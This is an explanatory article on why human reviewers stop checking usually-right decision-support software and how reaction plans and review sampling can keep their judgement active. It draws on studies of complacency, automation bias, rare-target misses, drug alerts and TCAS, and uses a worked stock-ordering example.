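# Reaction plans and review sampling: keeping human judgement active in AI-assisted decisions

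## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Reaction plans and review sampling are two controls for organisations in which software recommends decisions and people approve them. Such software is called decision support, and when nothing happens until a person agrees, the arrangement has a "human in the loop". Doctors work this way with tools that read scans, and recruiters with tools that sort applications. The person is there largely to catch the software's mistakes, but people tend to check a system less the more often it has been right, so this safeguard can weaken as the software improves.

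In an invented example, a distributor supplies shops from a central warehouse, and its software makes 10,000 recommendations a week about what stock to order. A recommendation is an action or classification that software proposes and a person may accept, change or reject. Five planners review them. Each week 2% of the recommendations, or 200, are wrong, and on the screen they look like the 9,800 good ones. If the planners split the work evenly, each gets 2,000 recommendations a week, or 400 a day, eight of them wrong. A planner who did nothing else for 40 hours would have 72 seconds for each recommendation, but planners have other work too, so they have less time than that.

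Suppose a supplier changes its pack size and the software, still using the old size, proposes 1,200 cases of tinned tomatoes when 120 would be enough. The sales history is one click away and shows that the shops have never sold more than 150 in a week. If the planner approves the order anyway, that is an error of commission, in which a person does something wrong because the system advised it. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system did not prompt the person to. For example, the software might treat a week of empty shelves as a week without demand and propose no order for a product that customers want. A planner who just works down the list of recommendations will not notice that this order is missing.

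Complacency is checking a system less than its errors warrant because it has usually been right. Automation bias is following a system's advice, or missing a problem it failed to flag, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. The two often occur together, but automation bias can also occur without complacency, as when a planner studies the sales history carefully and still defers to the software.

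In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly difficult standards for human oversight. The first is that people can take over when the system fails. The second is that they can spot its errors and decide whether to override them. The third, which they call synergy, is that people correct wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and software together do better than either would alone. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Five planners with rather less than 72 seconds per order are at some risk of being in that position.

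### Where the attention goes

A newly hired planner might check every recommendation against past sales, current stock and the promotions calendar. On average, 49 of every 50 checks confirm what the software proposed. At 72 seconds per check, the planner spends an hour for each wrong recommendation found, assuming they catch every one. Runs of correct recommendations can also be much longer than average. The chance that 100 in a row are all correct is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

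Meanwhile, the planner sees immediate results from other work, such as taking a supplier's call, dealing with a late lorry or answering a shop manager. The planner trims a check to make time for it, and 98 times in 100 nothing bad follows. The other two times, the planner may never hear about the problem, because the surplus tomatoes turn up in a warehouse count some weeks later and nobody traces them back to a single click. So the planner gradually checks less, without anyone ever deciding to stop.

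Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested for this pattern with a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In four 30-minute sessions, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The percentage of malfunctions it detected either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were noticing substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one.

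When monitoring was the only task, that difference disappeared, and people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was. This is arguably the more useful half of the study for anyone who runs an approval process, because it shows that people missed failures when other tasks took their attention, not because they were unable to see them.

The study compared steady and changing reliability, which is not quite the same as comparing good and bad automation. The result therefore supports the claim that people stop checking a predictable system more directly than the claim that they stop checking one that is usually right. Participants also spent only two hours at a simulator, and planners may behave differently after two years of using the software at work. Still, the distributor's software has both of the features that mattered in the study, a steady error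 rate and users with other work to do.

Experience and training offer little protection against complacency and automation bias, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They report complacency in both novices and experts, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and training or instructions do not prevent it. It occurs in teams as well as individuals, so requiring a second signature on each order does not guarantee protection against it. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. This would explain why a memo asking planners to be careful achieves so little, since it does not reduce their workload.

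In a review of complacency in health care, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 randomised crossover study in which AI assistance made clinicians' diagnoses faster and more accurate overall. But nearly half of the errors clinicians made with the AI were associated with being misled by it, at every level of expertise. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. Organisations will therefore not learn much by asking staff whether they are still thinking about the AI's recommendations.

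### Rare errors are harder to see

A planner who does look may still miss an error, especially when errors are rare. People miss targets more often when targets are uncommon, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) gave people an artificial version of airport baggage screening. The searchers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* and much of the later literature cite this fourfold rise. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes another experiment, in which volunteers from the general public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Professionals might do better than these volunteers.

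Experts are better at finding things, but they also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed mammography readers the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of them in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. The images were identical, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the gap. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) says the effect also occurs in airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. They have tried planting errors for people to find, which artificially raises the rate.

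The overall error rate may also understate the problem. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data from an airport screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 on only 27% of their appearances, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, makes the same point about mammograms. Cancer may be present in about one in a hundred, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. The distributor's 2% will also include some kinds of error that are rarer than others. If one wrong recommendation in twenty comes from a changed pack size, that is ten cases a week among 10,000, or two per planner, so a planner could easily go days without seeing one.

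Earlier work found that several causes together lead people to miss rare targets. Searchers become more willing to answer "nothing there". Their eyes often never land on the target, and when they do, people are more likely to dismiss a rare target as harmless. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 online displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

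People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the prevalence effect. On displays with a T, a statistical model that predicted success from mind wandering alone fitted about as well as models that also included how common the Ts were. Models without mind wandering fitted far worse. Mind wandering was self-reported and not experimentally assigned, so something else could have caused both the wandering and the misses. If the result holds up, though, the prevalence effect and complacency have much the same cause. After a long stretch with nothing to find, people's attention drifts to another task or to unrelated thoughts.

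These percentages do not transfer directly to stock orders, because comparing a quantity with a sales history is not a visual search, and the luggage volunteers had no software recommendation to rely on. But the two effects would plausibly multiply. The detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that a person catches, is roughly the share they examine times the share of those examined that they catch. If planners examine half of the wrong recommendations and catch 70% of those, their detection rate is 35%. They stop 70 of the week's 200 bad orders and approve the other 130.

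### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people pay less attention to a system because it is reliable, a more accurate system could lead to worse decisions. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, with professionals doing something close to their normal job. He paid 181 recruiters their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a post that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills, so the study had a correct answer for every candidate, which field studies of hiring normally lack.

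Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to one of four conditions: no AI, a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the truth. The instructions included the tool's accuracy. Recruiters got feedback on their first 12 decisions so that they could learn how far to trust the tool. The analysis covers the next 32 decisions and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

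| Tool | Share of advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The clearest result is in the last column. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They did not open significantly more sections of each CV, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking or hesitating. They were also much less likely to take the advice. This is good evidence that people adjust their effort to how reliable they believe a system is.

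The headline result, that people with the worse tool made better decisions, has much weaker support. When decisions are scored as right or wrong, the gap is one percentage point (p = 0.52). A gap at least that large would turn up by chance about half the time if the two tools had the same effect. Dell'Acqua had also registered a second measure in advance, a ten-point scale that gives more credit for confident correct answers. On that scale, people with the 75% tool scored higher, but the result is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls) and partly reflects how sure people felt.

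Later accounts have tended to omit these qualifications. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the results as "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, has written that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI, but the group with high-quality AI averaged two points higher, and that difference was not statistically significant either.

The benefit of the 75% tool came almost entirely from recruiters who reported considerable experience. These recruiters gained less than novices from the perfect tool, about 11 points compared with 17. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps with a mediocre system and hurts with an excellent one. This is consistent with the finding that experts are prone to complacency, but it suggests that they are also prone to relying too little on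 a good system.

A test on management consultants shows the damage more starkly, because the experimenters made sure that the AI would fail. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) worked with the Boston Consulting Group, which picked a problem that combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Mollick, a co-author, reports in Big Think that consultants got the answer right 84% of the time on their own, and 60 to 70% of the time with the AI. The experiment first circulated in 2023, so the AI was far weaker than anything a consultant would use now. A stronger system would fail on fewer problems, but the evidence above about rarity suggests that people might catch a smaller share of the failures that remained. The experiment also measures only what happens when the AI's advice is wrong, not how often it is wrong.

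### When checking less is the right choice

Much of this decline in checking is arguably reasonable. Checking takes time, so it is sensible to check a system less if it is nearly always right. The mathematical model in Dell'Acqua's paper describes someone who behaves sensibly throughout.

In the model a candidate is either good or bad, and *p* is the chance of a good one before any evidence comes in. The machine gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. Its precision is *a*: at *a* = 1 the score is pure noise, and as *a* grows the score becomes more informative. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the candidate is good:

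$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{p\,s^{a-1}}{p\,s^{a-1} + (1-p)(1-s)^{a-1}}$$

A correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter can go with the score, or can check the candidate, which subtracts *C* for the effort but reveals the truth for certain. Checking is worthwhile only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Suppose half of all candidates are good (*p* = 0.5), *C* is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. When the machine's accuracy parameter *a* is 2, the chance that the candidate is good is 80%, so the recruiter checks and gets it right. When *a* is 3, the same score implies 94%, so the recruiter skips the check and is wrong 6% of the time. The decision has become less accurate because the machine improved. Errors occur only when the machine is neither useless nor flawless, because the recruiter checks everything with a useless machine and doesn't need to check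 a flawless one.

But the recruiter's decision to skip the check is reasonable. It accepts a 6% chance of error to save effort that matters as much to the recruiter as a 10% chance of error. This stops being a good trade when the person who saves the effort doesn't bear the consequences of the error. At the distributor, a planner bears the full effort of checking but very little of the cost of 1,080 surplus cases of tomatoes, so skipping the check may be reasonable for the planner but quite unreasonable for the company.

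The model also assumes that effort reveals the truth, but the recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time unaided. Collins (2024) argues from this in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters relied on the tool too little, and that employers should take humans out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The better tool would have scored 85% alone, but recruiters who made the final decisions with its help scored 74%. He also doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy between the two tools would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The instructions for the two tools differed in several phrases as well as in the stated percentage, so it is unclear which of these differences the recruiters reacted to.

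The published averages show roughly how recruiters lost the 11 points. Out of 100 candidates, they departed from the 85% tool on about 26. To end up with 74 correct, they must have corrected about 8 of the tool's 15 errors and spoiled about 18 of its 85 good recommendations. Their detection rate was therefore about a half, and their false override rate (the share of correct recommendations that the person wrongly changes) was about a fifth. These estimates come from adjusted averages and may be unreliable, since the same calculation for the 75% tool gives a detection rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe. Even so, a low false override rate can cancel out much of the benefit of catching errors. At the distributor, planners who wrongly changed just 2% of the good recommendations would spoil 196 orders a week, almost as many as the 200 there are to catch.

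Collins is probably right about tasks where people have nothing to add. The recruiters were guessing test scores from a thin CV, and an algorithm built on the same data was likely to beat them. But planners sometimes have information that the software lacks, such as a phone call that morning about a strike at the supplier. A team also needs a way to know that the error rate is 2%, and that rate can drift. If a new product line pushed it to 6%, a team that approved everything would be slow to notice.

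So someone who checks less than they used to is not necessarily complacent. Complacency means checking less than the system's errors *warrant*. Evans and her co-authors think that missing rare things is probably adaptive in most of life, but may be less so in medical screening, where a miss does much more harm. A planner who approves a small top-up of paper bags unread and spends five minutes on a large order of fresh fish is not complacent, but one who spends three seconds on each is. To tell the two apart, the company needs a standard for how much checking each kind of order warrants, based on the cost of a check and the cost of an error.

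The distributor still needs to decide where planners should use their judgement, since they cannot examine everything, and to check that they are using it there. A reaction plan addresses the first need. It is a written procedure that ties each observable condition to a required response, a responsible person and a time limit, so that an order for eight times the usual quantity goes to a named planner for examination and a routine top-up does not. The approval log is not enough to show whether planners are using their judgement, because someone who approves all 2,000 recommendations unread is right 98% of the time, and their log differs from a perfect colleague's on only 40 lines. Review sampling provides that check. At intervals, someone draws a set of past decisions and examines how the planners made them and how good the decisions were.

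## What a reaction plan contains

Reaction plans come from manufacturing, where they are part of a document called a control plan. For each step in making a product, a control plan lists what to measure, how many items to sample, how often to sample them, and the reaction plan, which is what to do when a reading falls outside its limits. An example in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Guide to Control Plans*, written for vehicle makers in the UK, includes a yearly noise inspection, a monthly one, and one type of emissions inspection done on every vehicle.

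Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each gave their suppliers different instructions for control plans until they agreed on a common format in *Advanced Product Quality Planning (APQP) and Control Plan* (1994), published by AIAG, the American car industry's standards group. Makers of medical devices and aircraft have since adopted control plans too, according to Vandenbemden (2024), in *The AIAG Control Plan Manual*. When AIAG rewrote its guidance in 2024, the only noticeable change to the form was a new column for the responsible person. Martensen (2024), in *Controlling Your Plans for Process Control*, explains that this stops companies from writing "Notify Supervisor" as the entire reaction plan. The column holds a job title, so the plan doesn't need rewriting when somebody leaves.

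Factories that monitor a process statistically often use a more detailed version, the out-of-control action plan. They plot a measurement over time on a control chart, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below the average. If nothing has changed, a point lands outside those limits only about 0.27% of the time, so a point outside is a good reason to investigate. The chart only detects a change, so people still have to find and remove the cause. Montgomery and Jennings, in *Statistical Methods in Process Monitoring and Control*, therefore call an action plan for these signals "vital".

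Engineers usually draw the plan as a flowchart. It begins with an activator, the signal that triggers the plan. Checkpoints follow. Each is a question about one possible cause and leads to a terminator, the action that fixes that cause. The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* builds a small plan from 25 samples of electrical coils. Investigators traced one odd sample to a new supplier, one to an overheated oven and one to the wrong die. If a later sample has an unusual average (the activator), the operator asks whether the die is the right one (a checkpoint) and changes it if not (a terminator). The investigators never explained a fourth odd sample. A reaction plan covers only the causes somebody has already found, so it also needs a route for cases that match none of them.

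### A chemical plant's plan

*Using Failure Modes and Effects Analysis as a Problem-Solving Guideline* (Appollis, van Dyk and Matope, 2020) describes such a plan at a South African chemical company. The plant already had tables of possible failures, with their causes and remedies, but nobody used them. The researchers linked the tables to a control chart, so that an abnormal reading directed the operator to the relevant table.

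In their worked example, the concentration of a raw material went outside its limits. The table listed four possible causes, each scored from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The three scores are multiplied together, and the cause with the highest result is checked first. Operator error scored 8 × 1 × 1 = 8, while poor stirring and a faulty control system scored 24 each. Water leaking through a pump seal came first with 8 × 2 × 8 = 128, largely because it is hard to detect. The operator noticed a rise in temperature and a drop in pressure, both signs of a leak, asked a supervisor to call maintenance, and arranged to stop the process before the next batch. If the table had not covered the problem, the supervisor would have taken over, followed if necessary by a team from several departments. Operators must also report anything missing from the table so that engineers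 can add it.

Variation in the final product fell by 63%, and the share outside specification fell from 32% to 16%. This is weak evidence for the plan itself, because there were only 20 measurements before the change and 13 after it, and the company introduced the control charts at the same time. The published flowchart also lacks time limits. The signal appeared at the sixth reading, but the process ran unaltered until the thirteenth while staff worked through the table.

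### The parts of a plan for recommendations

A wrong stock order can look just like a right one, unlike a factory reading, which is visibly inside or outside its limits. A reaction plan for software recommendations therefore has to start with conditions that a computer can check before a planner sees the order. The order for tinned tomatoes, which was for eight times what the product sold in its best week, illustrates the parts of such a plan.

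The trigger might be any order above three times the product's sales in its best week, which moves the tomatoes from the follow-directly route to a second look. The planner for tinned goods is responsible, or a deputy when the planner is away. The plan also lists the evidence to consult: the sales history, the stock count and the supplier's current price list, which shows the new pack size. At least some of this evidence should come from outside the software, because an explanation the software generates from the old pack size will still look coherent.

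The time limit is the supplier's cut-off for that day's orders. If nobody has responded by then, a safe default applies. Holding the order is probably the right default for tomatoes, but it would leave the milk shelves empty within days, so repeating the last accepted quantity is safer for milk. The worst default is to let the recommendation through at the deadline, because an overloaded planner can then clear the queue by ignoring it.

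The escalation step names who decides next if the planner has looked at the evidence and still can't explain the quantity. The last part of the plan is a record of who decided, why, and what they consulted. Reviewers and whoever maintains the plan will need it later. For example, once somebody has traced the tomatoes to a changed pack size, the company can add a trigger that compares pack sizes directly.

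### Choosing the triggers

Six kinds of trigger are plausible for the distributor, and each can fail.

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The order is worth more than £5,000 | Small errors get through, however many there are |
| Reversibility | The supplier won't take the goods back | An order that the company could cancel is no safer if nobody notices the error in time |
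| Model confidence | The software reports confidence below 80% | The software can be confident and wrong, especially when an input is wrong |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The product is new to the range | Inputs look normal although something behind them has changed |
| Missing data | A week of sales records is absent | The system fills the gap with a zero, which looks like a real figure |
| Disagreement with a simple rule | The order is over three times average weekly sales | It fires on every big promotion, and stays silent if the rule and the software share the same bad data |

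Stakes and reversibility concern how much harm an error would do, and the other four concern how likely an error is. A plan needs some of each, because a very large order may be routine, and a doubtful order for paper bags may not be worth reviewing.

Model confidence, though convenient because the software already calculates it, would probably miss the tomato error. The demand forecast was fine, but it was converted with an old pack size, which would not have lowered the model's confidence. Comparing the order with average sales would easily catch the error. Average sales are a crude forecast, but the comparison goes wrong for different reasons than the software does, so it is useful as a check.

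None of these triggers can fire on an order that the software never proposed. To catch errors of omission, the plan also needs a trigger based on the stock itself, such as a product that has run out with no order pending.

### The distributor's plan

The figures below are placeholders.

| | Follow directly | Second look | Stop and escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None of the conditions to the right applies | Any of: over three times average weekly sales or the best week on record; worth over £5,000; non-returnable and above the usual quantity; confidence below 80%; new product; sales data missing; out of stock with no order proposed | Any of: no valid supplier or price record; product under a safety recall; more than 20 second looks in a day on one supplier's products |
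| Response | Software places the order | Planner examines the evidence, then accepts, changes or rejects | Software blocks the order until someone finds the cause |
| Responsible person | Supply manager, for the route as a whole | Planner for that product group, or deputy | Supply manager |
| Evidence to consult | None before ordering | Sales history, stock count, promotions calendar, supplier's price list | The same, plus a call to the supplier |
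| Time limit | Immediate | Supplier's cut-off that day | Two hours |
| Default if nobody responds | Not needed | Last accepted quantity; no order if the product is new | Order stays blocked |
| Escalation | To the operations director, if later reviews find too many errors | To the supply manager, if the planner can't explain the quantity | To the operations director, after two hours |
| Record | Automatic log | Quantity, evidence consulted, reason | Cause found, and any change to the plan |
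| Orders per week | 8,950 | 1,000 | 50 |

The trigger based on the number of second looks uses the same reasoning as a control chart. One odd order is probably an isolated case, but twenty from the same supplier in a day suggest a common cause, such as a corrupted price file. Sending the orders to planners one at a time would hide this pattern.

Each planner now examines 200 orders a week instead of facing 2,000, which takes a little over 13 hours at four minutes each. Suppose the triggers pick out 120 of the week's 200 wrong orders. About one in nine of the orders people examine is then wrong, up from one in fifty, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare errors. If people catch 70% of those 120, they stop 84 bad orders, compared with 70 in the earlier estimate without a plan.

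The gain is modest, and it depends entirely on the triggers. The other 80 wrong orders go through unexamined. If the triggers were no better than chance, the 1,050 examined orders would contain only 21 errors, and people would catch about 15 of them, far fewer than inattentive planners would catch without a plan. Examining fewer orders also means people spoil fewer good ones. If they spoil 2% of the good orders they examine, that is about 19 a week, compared with 196 if they examined everything.

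### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospitals have tested a trigger based on stakes. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software can warn that it interacts with another drug the patient already takes. Many of these warnings don't matter much, and doctors learn to click past them. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that tiered the alerts by severity with one that presented them all the same way.

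| Severity of alert | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The differences are large, but a rate of exactly 100% is suspicious. It suggests a hard stop, where the software blocks the prescription until the doctor changes it. If so, the figure doesn't show whether doctors paid more attention. The second row is therefore more informative. The study also compared two hospitals that may have differed in other ways, and acceptance does not mean the decision was correct.

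Later evidence is much less encouraging. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Most overrides seem to have been reasonable, since pharmacists who reviewed them recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood thinners triggered almost half of all the alerts. The software searched over too long a period for drugs that might interact, and did not use patient data, such as heart-rhythm measurements, that would have ruled out many of the alerts.

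This was a failure of the trigger. The companies that supply the severity ratings know nothing about the individual patient, so they rate each pair of drugs for a generic one, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. The ratings reflect how bad an interaction could be, but not how likely it is to harm a particular patient. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

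The distributor could make the same mistake by sending every order above £5,000 for a second look. If most of these are routine weekly soft drink deliveries, planners will learn that a flag means nothing. It would help to count how often each trigger fires and how often the planner then changes the order. At the hospital, fixing the alert for one drug combination could have removed nearly half of all alerts.

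### When pilots must follow at once

Most reaction plans send the highest-stakes cases to a person to examine. Airliners do the reverse with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), because a pilot who stops to examine its advice may run out of time. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and first issues a traffic advisory, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach according to an *ACAS Safety Letter*, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A pilot who departs from the instruction can therefore defeat the other crew's manoeuvre.

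On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend. A few seconds later their collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb, but they kept descending. The crew of a Boeing cargo aircraft were also descending, following their own TCAS advisory. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator. The Tupolev crew had no clear rule for choosing between the two instructions. The BFU found that the international regulations were ambiguous and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

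According to IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, the rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the advisory promptly, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to tell the controller immediately if they have to depart from that instruction. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, says the exception is a more dangerous threat, such as terrain or a stall. As a reaction plan, this has a trigger, a responsible person, a time limit of seconds and one narrow exception.

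Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS resolution advisories (RAs) correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. It assessed 1,032 of the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, pilots were following 38% correctly, flying in the opposite direction in 34%, and responding too weakly or excessively in the rest.

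Eight seconds is a strict cutoff, because a pilot is normally assumed to take five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots were following 55% by 12 seconds and flying the wrong way in 17%. Almost all of the improvement came from instructions to level off, where correct responses rose from 43% to 63%. For instructions to climb or descend, they rose only from 24% to 26%. This comparison may slightly understate how well pilots respond, because advisories that crews obey quickly may end sooner, so the longer group may contain more of the poor responses. Even so, slow reactions don't seem to explain most of the failures to climb or descend.

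The radar data can't show why pilots departed from the rule. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, and the airline association IATA, pilots reported not following 15% of advisories. The main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. This is a natural but poor reason to trust one's own judgement, because the aircraft in the window may not be the one on the display, as the pilots' association IFALPA warns in FlightGlobal. It probably doesn't explain every departure either, since Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

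They also found a failure that is harder to notice. Over two weeks, 696 of 122,068 airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. Nearby aircraft still appear on the display in that mode, so the crew may not notice the mistake. The distributor faces the same risk, because a week with a trigger switched off looks just like a week with no problems. Entering a test order that should set off the trigger would show whether it is on.

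Automating the response is one possible remedy. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. A training programme was effective. An automatic response increased full compliance overall, but it greatly reduced the time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to pass through another aircraft's altitude. A default that is safe in most cases can still be wrong for a particular manoeuvre.

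### Do written rules stop people thinking?

One objection is that a reaction plan moves the judgement from the planner into a document. The company has told planners that an order on the follow-directly route needs no thought. On the second-look route, the planner may open the sales history because the plan requires it, without really reading it. The sorting is also automated, so people can become complacent about that too and assume that any order without a flag is fine.

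The objection is right about unflagged orders. The plan deliberately has nobody examine them individually, so it won't catch their errors before the goods are on order. Managers who forget this may believe they have human oversight of 10,000 orders when they have it for about 1,000.

It is less convincing as a general claim about rules. The TCAS rule is about as clear as a rule can be, and lives are at stake, yet pilots often don't follow it. At one hospital, doctors overrode nearly nine in ten of the most severe alerts. In both settings people still used their own judgement, sometimes well and sometimes badly. Whether a rule makes people stop thinking probably depends on what they have to do to follow it. People can answer "Confirm that you have checked this order" with just a click, but "Enter the quantity you would order, and the reason" is harder to answer without looking at something.

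The main reply is that the plan frees attention for the orders that need it. Compared with a planner who has 400 orders a day, one who has 40, with four minutes for each, is more like the people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulations whose only task was monitoring. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't involve a written plan, and it holds only if managers let planners keep the freed time. If managers cut the team from five planners to two because the queue is shorter, each will have 100 second looks a day and the benefit will largely disappear.

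Routines can also prompt people to think when they otherwise wouldn't. Most healthcare workers don't routinely work with colleagues to fix the underlying causes of problems, according to *Effective Metaroutines for Organizational Problem Solving*, which argues that a well-designed routine can help them do so. The chemical plant's plan prompts this kind of thinking by requiring operators to report what the table left out. The distributor could do the same by letting planners pull any order out of the follow-directly route, for example after a call about a strike at the supplier, and asking them why. Each reason could become a new trigger. If planners go three months without pulling any orders, either the triggers are working very well or nobody is checking that route any more, and no one can tell which from the plan alone.

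## Where to draw the line between following and checking

The triggers in the distributor's plan, such as confidence below 80%, were placeholders. To choose better ones, the company needs to work out when a second look is worth what it costs.

If the company follows a recommendation directly, it loses money only when the recommendation is wrong. The expected loss is *pL*, where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error.

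A second look costs *c*, which is mostly the planner's time. If the recommendation is wrong, the planner catches the error with probability *d*, the detection rate for orders that get a second look. Otherwise the company still loses *L*. If the recommendation is right, the planner may spoil it, which happens with probability *f* (the false override rate) and costs *K*. The expected cost of looking is therefore *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fK*. Looking pays when this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

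$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,K$$

The left side is the expected saving from errors caught, and the right side is the cost of the look plus the expected damage to good orders. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{c + fK}{dL + fK}$$

Suppose a four-minute check costs the company €4. Planners catch 60% of the errors in the orders they check, and each uncaught error costs €500. They also spoil 1% of the good orders they check, at €200 each. The threshold for checking an order is then an error probability of 6/302, or about 2.0%.

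The software's average error rate is also 2%, so checking a random order roughly breaks even. Checking all 10,000 orders would save €60,000 a week and cost €59,600, of which €19,600 is damage to good orders. Sorting the orders first makes a large difference. The 1,050 that the plan sends to people contain 120 of the 200 errors, and checking them gains about €29,900 a week. Checking the other 8,950, of which fewer than 1% are wrong, would lose about €29,500 a week.

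The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Case | What changes | Look when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | Nothing | 2.0% |
| Complacent planner | *d* = 0.2 | 5.9% |
| Complacent planner who also looks faster | *d* = 0.2, *c* = €1 | 2.9% |
| Planner who spoils a fifth of good orders | *f* = 0.2 | 12.9% |
| Large order of fresh fish | *L* = €5,000, *K* = €2,000 | 0.8% |
| Small top-up of paper bags | *L* = €20, *K* = €8 | 34% |

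The last two rows show why a planner can reasonably approve an order for paper bags without reading it but study an order for fish. The row on spoiled orders uses roughly the false override rate of the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment. A reviewer who changes good recommendations that often should be shown only the most doubtful recommendations.

The placeholder trigger of 80% confidence now looks far too lax. If the score is accurate, an order at 85% confidence has a 15% chance of being wrong. Checking it would be worth about €39, but this trigger lets it through without a check.

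### How the planner's attention moves the line

If complacency cuts the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold rises from 2.0% to 5.9%. For an order with a 4% chance of being wrong, a check by an attentive planner gains the company about €6 on average, while a check by an inattentive one loses about €2. A plan that suits attentive reviewers is therefore wrong for inattentive ones, even if the software and the orders stay the same.

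The formula shows that a careless look isn't worth €4, but improving the looks may be a cheaper remedy than making fewer of them. Raising *d* from 0.2 back to 0.6 on the 120 errors in the second-look queue would save €24,000 a week, which would pay for a lot of extra planner time.

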